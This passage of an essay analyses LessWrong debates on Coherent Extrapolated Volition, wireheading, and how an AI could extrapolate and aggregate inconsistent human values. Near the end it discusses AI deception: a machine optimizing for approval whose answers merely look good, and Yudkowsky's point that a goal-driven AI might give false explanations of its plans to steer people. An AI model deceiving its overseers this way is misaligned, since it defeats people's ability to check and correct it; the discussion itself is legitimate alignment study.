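The three can differ. A smoker may desire a cigarette, endorse quitting, and actually want stress relief, which a walk would provide better. Enjoyment is different from all three. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that extra dopamine makes rats work harder for a reward without making them enjoy it more.

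The supporter answered that an AI could consider far more possibilities than a person can. Nobody living 10,000 years ago would have predicted bread, beer or cars, yet people now like all of them. The sceptic accepted this but replied that people come to like things they wouldn't have endorsed beforehand, and also like things they don't endorse even while liking them. The supporter then said the aim was to find things people would both like and endorse, since liking without endorsement leads to drugs or wireheading.

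The sceptic then defined two sets. Set A contains the plans that would maximize our values if carried out, and set B contains the plans that we would endorse once they were explained to us. The sceptic was prepared to believe that at least one plan is in both sets. They had no opinion on whether a method that could find plans in A would be noticeably worse at finding plans in both, because any such method was too far outside their experience. They ended by telling the supporter to go for it, "I guess."

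This grants less than it may seem to. The supporter had said that people would prefer the AI's answers once they saw them, which requires every plan the AI picks from A to be in B as well. An overlap guarantees only one. If A held 1,000 plans and people would endorse 10 of them, the sets would overlap, but an AI that chose at random from A would pick a plan people endorsed only 1% of the time. (If exactly one plan were best, an overlap would be enough, because that plan would have to be in B.)

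An AI could improve the odds by explaining each plan and discarding those that people rejected. But the LessWrong user Marcello had objected to CEV that people might be convinced of almost anything if the arguments were put in the right order. If so, what belongs in B is undefined until somebody decides how to explain the plans. For a coalition, what belongs in B would also depend on which subagents were in charge when they heard the explanation.

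### Would pleasure be enough?

Wireheading means producing pleasure directly in the brain, without the events that normally cause it. If people value things only for the pleasure they bring, wireheading would be the most efficient way to get what they want. The chain from box to diamond would end there.

Bugmaster asked TheOtherDave why a rational person would ever choose a year's holiday with all expenses paid over a year of wireheading, which would give nearly the greatest possible pleasure with few or no after-effects. TheOtherDave gave two possible reasons. The person might use the year to earn enough for two years of wireheading later. Or they might value a project more than their own pleasure, such as bringing up their children or buying malaria nets for other people, and expect to get more of it done without wireheading. Only the second reason involves a goal other than the person's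 own pleasure. The attribution of these reasons is secure because Bugmaster later referred someone to "my response to TheOtherDave".

Bugmaster, who wanted to know whether their dislike of wireheading was a bias, then removed the first reason by extending the offer to a whole lifetime, and the second by imagining a world without scarcity, where nobody else needs help. The reply is unlabelled but very probably TheOtherDave's, since it answers the question Bugmaster had put to them. They wrote that they ought to wirehead if nothing they did could advance anything they valued more than pleasure. If they would get the same benefits either way, there would be nothing they ought or ought not to do, which they thought sounded "kind of cool, actually".

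A companion comment, probably also theirs, gives the general rule that they would endorse wireheading if it gave more pleasure and didn't require giving up anything they valued more than pleasure. They called these big "ifs" and couldn't readily imagine a world in which both held. So in these comments, pleasure is one of several things they value, and not the one they value most.

The rule needs a small repair because it compares the gain with each loss separately. Suppose wireheading adds pleasure worth 10 units but takes away friendship worth 6 and useful work worth 6. The rule permits wireheading because neither loss is as large as the gain, but the losses total 12, so the person ends up worse off. The answer to Bugmaster avoids this problem where it recommends the act with the highest expected value, which takes all the losses into account. Bugmaster's imaginary world doesn't obviously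 meet the condition, because people with no material needs would still have friends to keep and things to find out.

Some LessWrong users thought it was a confusion to value anything besides pleasure. One argued that people who say they care about the world really care about the feelings they expect it to give them. If this user got something they had wanted and felt no reward, they would conclude that they had mispredicted the reward, not that they valued the thing for its own sake. A good reply used an imaginary AI that always takes the action it predicts will produce the most paperclips. This AI could rewrite its own beliefs so that it expects an astronomical number of paperclips. But it currently predicts that the rewriting would produce no new paperclips, so it has no reason to do it. An agent can therefore aim to change the world rather than its own expectations. The example doesn't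 prove that humans are like this, but it shows that TheOtherDave's position makes sense.

In the companion comment, TheOtherDave also rejects outright the easiest way to make wireheading acceptable, which is to edit the person so that they value only pleasure. TheOtherDave was relaxed about a changed taste for peppers, but this edit would remove their reasons for doing almost everything else. The edited person would presumably be glad of it, but that gives the unedited person no reason to agree, since they would judge by the values they were about to lose.

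The coalition account makes the refusal less secure. A subagent that cared only about pleasure would gain a great deal from a lifetime of the greatest possible pleasure, and would have no further use for credibility once it had secured that. The coalition that wrote the comment would refuse, but a different coalition might be in charge when somebody made the offer.

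## Could an AI work out what people really want, and should it decide?

CEV relies on what an improved version of each person would want. If what Dave wants already depends on which subagents are in charge, what an improved Dave would want probably also depends on how the AI improves Dave.

### Choosing among improved Daves

TheOtherDave raised this problem in a comment on *A Brief Tutorial on Preferences in AI*, a LessWrong post about methods for learning and representing people's preferences. Its author hoped these methods would help with CEV, and was especially interested in working out a person's utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers) from inconsistent behaviour. Two existing algorithms treated inconsistencies as random departures from a true utility function. But neuroeconomics suggested that at least three brain systems produce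 human choices, and that only one of them resembles a true utility function.

A user called steven0461 didn't see why an AI should look at behaviour at all, since they had always taken CEV to mean simulating a smarter version of a person and asking it for its utility function. The reply was almost certainly from TheOtherDave, because the writer called their own smarter version "Dave2". The writer thought steven0461's method could work if Dave2 had a utility function with the right relationship to Dave's volition and stated it when asked. If Dave2 had one but didn't state it fully, the AI might learn more from the preferences Dave2 expressed. If Dave2 had no such function, perhaps because the AI had made Dave2 in the wrong way, nothing the AI did with Dave2 would necessarily help.

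Another commenter asked whether there was only one way to make a smarter version, and whether the AI should average the versions if they disagreed. TheOtherDave assumed there were many ways, because a single one seemed "implausibly neat". They saw an infinite regress even if one version were obviously the best, because someone would have to build a system to decide which improved Dave to consult. If Dave could trust that system to choose ethically, it would already have solved the problem of automating ethics, and TheOtherDave asked, "What work is left for CEV to do?"

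The choice of extrapolation procedure could determine whether people's worst desires are removed. In a discussion of *A review of proposals toward safe AI* (2011), a commenter criticised Coherent Aggregated Volition, a variant of CEV by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that balances people's desires as they are, without extrapolating them. The commenter objected that it would include people's desires for the death of other groups. Someone asked for evidence that extrapolation would remove those desires. The commenter conceded that CEV never really specifies its extrapolation procedure, and that they could imagine some procedures that would probably remove the desires and some that wouldn't. The questioner thought this was more than an implementation detail, because people favoured extrapolating from human minds on the grounds that a written ethical theory could go horribly wrong, and that is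 a poor reason if extrapolation can go wrong just as badly.

I think the regress is weaker than TheOtherDave's question suggests,

 because people can often choose a good judge without being able to decide the case. A patient who knows no medicine can still pick a doctor by training and past results. No improved Dave has past results, though, so the builders would have to choose a procedure on its merits, and that is partly an ethical choice. CEV would still have work to do, but it would start from the builders' own judgement about what counts as an improvement.

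TheOtherDave hadn't thought of averaging, but accepted it as better than anything else they could think of. The AI would take the utility functions of every possible Dave and every possible version of everyone else, multiply each by a weight, and add up the results.

Averaging runs into a problem of scale. Suppose version A gives 10 to living in the city and 0 to the country, while version B gives 0 to the city and 8 to the country. With equal weights, the city wins with an average of 5 to the country's 4. Now double all of B's numbers. B still has exactly the same preferences, including between gambles, but the country now wins with an average of 8. Somebody has to decide how to compare the two scales and how to weight the versions. If the AI can make nine slight variations of A and only one of B, counting them all equally gives A's outlook nine times as much influence. Averaging therefore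 replaces the question of which Dave to consult with the question of how much each one should count, which is no easier.

Yudkowsky's answer was more cautious. His AI was meant to hold back when it was hard to predict how a person might turn out. This avoids adding up scores when the possible versions of the person agree, but someone still has to decide which versions count.

Other commenters in the thread disagreed about whether an approximate answer would be useful. One compared it to shooting with a bow at a tiny target several miles away. Another expected to hit the target, if not the bullseye, and to end up with a slightly worse world than a perfect answer would produce. The first replied that people judge an approximation by the futures they can imagine, while an AI would search all the futures it could bring about. If one bizarre future scored slightly higher than the rest, the AI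 would choose it, however horrible people would find it. This is a serious objection to averaging if the AI has got the individual utility functions wrong, but if they are accurate, a future that every version finds horrible will also get a low average score.

### If some people are jerks

In the thread where they described Dave as a coalition, TheOtherDave said that nothing about CEV seemed specific enough to object to. wedrifid reminded them of the objection that some people are jerks. TheOtherDave admitted to having been sloppy and said they had meant the mechanism of extrapolation, not its target (the person or group whose wants the AI extrapolates). They still thought the objection was very confused.

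This led wedrifid to argue that someone at odds with a group should want an AI to extrapolate only their own wants. In their notation, Dave should prefer CEV(Dave) to CEV(group). CEV(Dave) would still take account of the others, to exactly the degree Dave wanted.

TheOtherDave replied that if Dave is a coalition, the same reasoning applies inside Dave, and each subagent should want the AI to leave most of Dave out. A subagent might do better under CEV(group) than under CEV(Dave) if its values had a larger share of support in the group than within Dave. TheOtherDave concluded that whether Dave is a jerk matters no more than whether New Jersey or the Green Party is one, since all three are temporary collections of agents.

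For example, suppose the group has ten people, each with ten equally strong subagents. Two of Dave's subagents share certain values, as do 38 of the 90 in other people. Those values then have the support of 20% of Dave but 40% of the group. If the AI chose whose values to carry out by a lottery, with chances in proportion to support, these values would be twice as likely to win under CEV(group) as under a CEV of Dave alone.

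The subagent might still be wrong to prefer CEV(group), because it also matters whose values win when its own lose. Suppose it scores 10 if its own values win, 5 if those of another part of Dave win, and 0 if those of a stranger with different values win. Its expected score is (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 5) = 6 under CEV(Dave), but only (0.4 × 10) + (0.08 × 5) = 4.4 under CEV(group), because Dave's other eight subagents make up only 8% of the group. Subagents that share a body and a life probably have more in common than strangers, which favours CEV(Dave). But TheOtherDave claimed only that the answer isn't clear, which is correct.

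They also said that CEV(Dave) can't be more mixed than CEV(group), since the group includes Dave. This is true of the number of different values, but not of how evenly they are divided. Dave's ten subagents might be split evenly while the other 90 all took one side, which would put 95% of the group on that side. The mistake doesn't weaken TheOtherDave's case, since a subagent on the larger side would have an excellent reason to prefer the group.

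wedrifid was uncomfortable with the common remark that "coherent" applies only to groups, since an individual's values can conflict too. But having already decided which parts counted as "me", wedrifid wanted only those in the target. Adding somebody else's amygdala would corrupt it with a certain amount of jerkiness. TheOtherDave, as before, doubted that Dave had made any such decision, or that Dave's parts would stick to one if they could put their own values into effect across the world.

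TheOtherDave thought the jerks inside Dave were, at best, a reason to extrapolate only some of Dave. But a part of Dave without internal conflicts would be too simple for any ruling coalition to trust with that much power. So the target must either be too simple to count as a human being or include inconsistent values, "aka Jerks". They added that Solzhenitsyn had said it more poetically, presumably thinking of his line about good and evil dividing every human heart.

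This argument confuses having inconsistent values with being a jerk. Someone torn between a quiet life and an adventurous one has inconsistent values without any part of them being a jerk. An AI could in principle leave out a person's cruelty and keep plenty of their other conflicts, and the result would still be recognizably human. TheOtherDave makes a better point, that somebody has to decide which parts are cruel, and in Dave's case that would be whichever coalition happened to be in charge. TheOtherDave admitted that this is a matter of degree, because some of Dave's endorsements hardly ever change. If every coalition that ever speaks for Dave would reject cruelty, wedrifid's method works well enough for cruelty.

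### Food for a thirty-year voyage

Earlier in the same thread, TheOtherDave had defended letting something other than people's present preferences decide. They asked another commenter to imagine leaving Earth for thirty years on a spaceship. The commenter could either choose all the food immediately, with no time for research, or have no say and let an expert stock the ship after analysing the commenter's body. TheOtherDave asked how each choice would turn out for the commenter, and for a hundred arbitrarily selected people on similar ships.

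The commenter would choose the expert, if the expert understood nutrition much better than today's specialists. But they thought nutrition was a special case, because what keeps a body healthy is fairly objective and people who fully understood it would disagree very little. Many choices about values are subjective. People also mostly don't mind what others eat, but they do mind if others give false testimony, counterfeit money or torture simulated minds. The commenter preferred a Friendly AI that would let people choose for themselves wherever they could recover from a mistake, and would offer expert advice to anyone who wanted it.

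TheOtherDave answered that the expert needn't be perfect. A more reliable process for making decisions will get better results than a less reliable one, even if the less reliable one is "ask my own brain and do what it tells me". A person choosing between them should ask which is more reliable, not which one is inside their head. The commenter worried that deciding for others could force them into wrong decisions. TheOtherDave replied that leaving people to decide for themselves could do that too.

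This is a good reply to anyone who trusts their own judgement just because it is theirs, but reliability isn't the only thing that matters. Suppose each of the hundred travellers independently has a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake with their own food, while the expert's method has a 5% chance of containing an error that kills everybody. On average, 20 people die if they choose for themselves and 5 die if the expert chooses. But separate mistakes almost certainly wouldn't kill all hundred, and the expert's error would. If it matters most that somebody survives, letting people choose for themselves is safer, even though it is less reliable. The commenter's proposal to leave recoverable choices to individuals also fits this case badly, because nobody can restock a ship halfway through the voyage.

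The commenter eventually explained that they only thought their current preferences were better overall than CEV if the two couldn't be mixed, not that those preferences were the best possible guide. They were open to other processes outside their own brain. TheOtherDave had been challenging a stronger claim than the commenter wanted to make, and said this seemed a good place to stop. The discussion ended without a standard for judging which process is more reliable about values. For food, the standard is whether the traveller stays healthy, but for values it would have to be something like what the person really wants, which is hard to pin down given TheOtherDave's own inconsistency.

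People still disagree about whether such a standard exists. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a brief for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, Li (2026) observes that efforts to align AI tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, an assumption philosophers increasingly see problems with. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a proposed alternative to CEV, looks for a standard in biology, on the grounds that evolution shaped human social behaviour and that scientists can use this to predict it. A critic of equating human values with what is good replied that those values conflict every day and include ambition and dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI. On who should decide, another commenter argued that an AI acting for a group can't be safe for individuals unless each has a meaningful say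 over the preferences that concern them. This would limit what the AI could decide, even if the AI were the more reliable judge.

### How would anyone know it worked?

TheOtherDave's rule about reliability helps only if people can tell which process is more reliable. The sceptic in the discussion of *Why are we not starting to map human values?*, who may well have been TheOtherDave, thought CEV made this very hard. The post proposed a map of human values partly to measure how an early AI was handling them. The sceptic replied that people on LessWrong generally thought it possible, and necessary, to build an AI more reliable than human brains. On that assumption, it would be silly to reject the AI because its answers didn't match ours. Similarly, when DNA evidence contradicts Linnaeus's classification of species, biologists conclude that the classification was wrong.

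But then a disagreement can't show that the builders made a mistake. The sceptic had been asking for years how anyone could know that they had built the machine properly and hadn't "miss[ed] a decimal point somewhere".

The argument is right about hard questions but too strong about easy ones. If DNA evidence moved a beetle to a neighbouring genus, biologists would correct the old classification, but if it grouped elephants with mushrooms, they would suspect a laboratory error. A disagreement is evidence of a fault only to the extent that a faulty machine would disagree with us more often than a sound one. Suppose the builders think there is a 50% chance of a fault. If sound and faulty machines would each reject our answer to a hard question 30% of the time, a disagreement leaves that chance at 50%. On an easy question, a sound machine might disagree 1% of the time and a faulty one 20%. A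 single disagreement then raises the chance of a fault to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%.

A map of values could therefore be useful as a list of easy test questions for an AI. The post's author thought the law's rules about murder were fairly clear, and commenters raised difficult cases such as abortion, war and euthanasia. Those cases would make poor tests, but everyone agrees that plenty of other killings are wrong. Still, passing the easy tests wouldn't prove much. As one commenter pointed out, the law lets a person spend their life making paperclips, but people would rightly call an AI with the same ambition a failure. A misplaced decimal point might leave all the easy answers unchanged and affect only situations nobody had thought to test.

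Even if people would prefer the machine's answers once they saw them, as the CEV supporter claims, their approval wouldn't show that the machine was sound. A machine whose fault was that it aimed at people's approval would also give answers that looked excellent to them.

Holden Karnofsky proposed a more careful check in his exchange with Yudkowsky about "tool AI", which would show people plans without carrying them out. The program would print its plan and answer questions about the likely effects, using fixed procedures that didn't pursue any goal. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe and desirable, carry them out by other means, and automate more only after the program had proved reliable. He thought such experiments would work better than trying to develop a theory of Friendliness first.

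In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) doubted that people could check an AI's plans. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. Choosing explanations that people will like doesn't solve this, because an AI that cared only about getting a good outcome might give a false explanation if believing it would lead people to that outcome.

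His alternative was to understand the machine itself. The builders of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, didn't know which moves it would make, but they understood exactly how it found them. Yudkowsky thought it was not at all clear how to do the same for philosophy, where programmers would have to write a program they could know would reach the right answer to a puzzle they hadn't solved. Chess also has an advantage he didn't mention here, because a broken chess program loses games and people can notice the fault.

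The supporter of CEV argued that even if the method didn't work perfectly, it should produce an AI friendly enough to follow people's orders and the intent behind them. As a fallback, people could then try to restrict the AI to doing that. This would make many mistakes less harmful, unless they were in the part of the AI that makes it follow orders.
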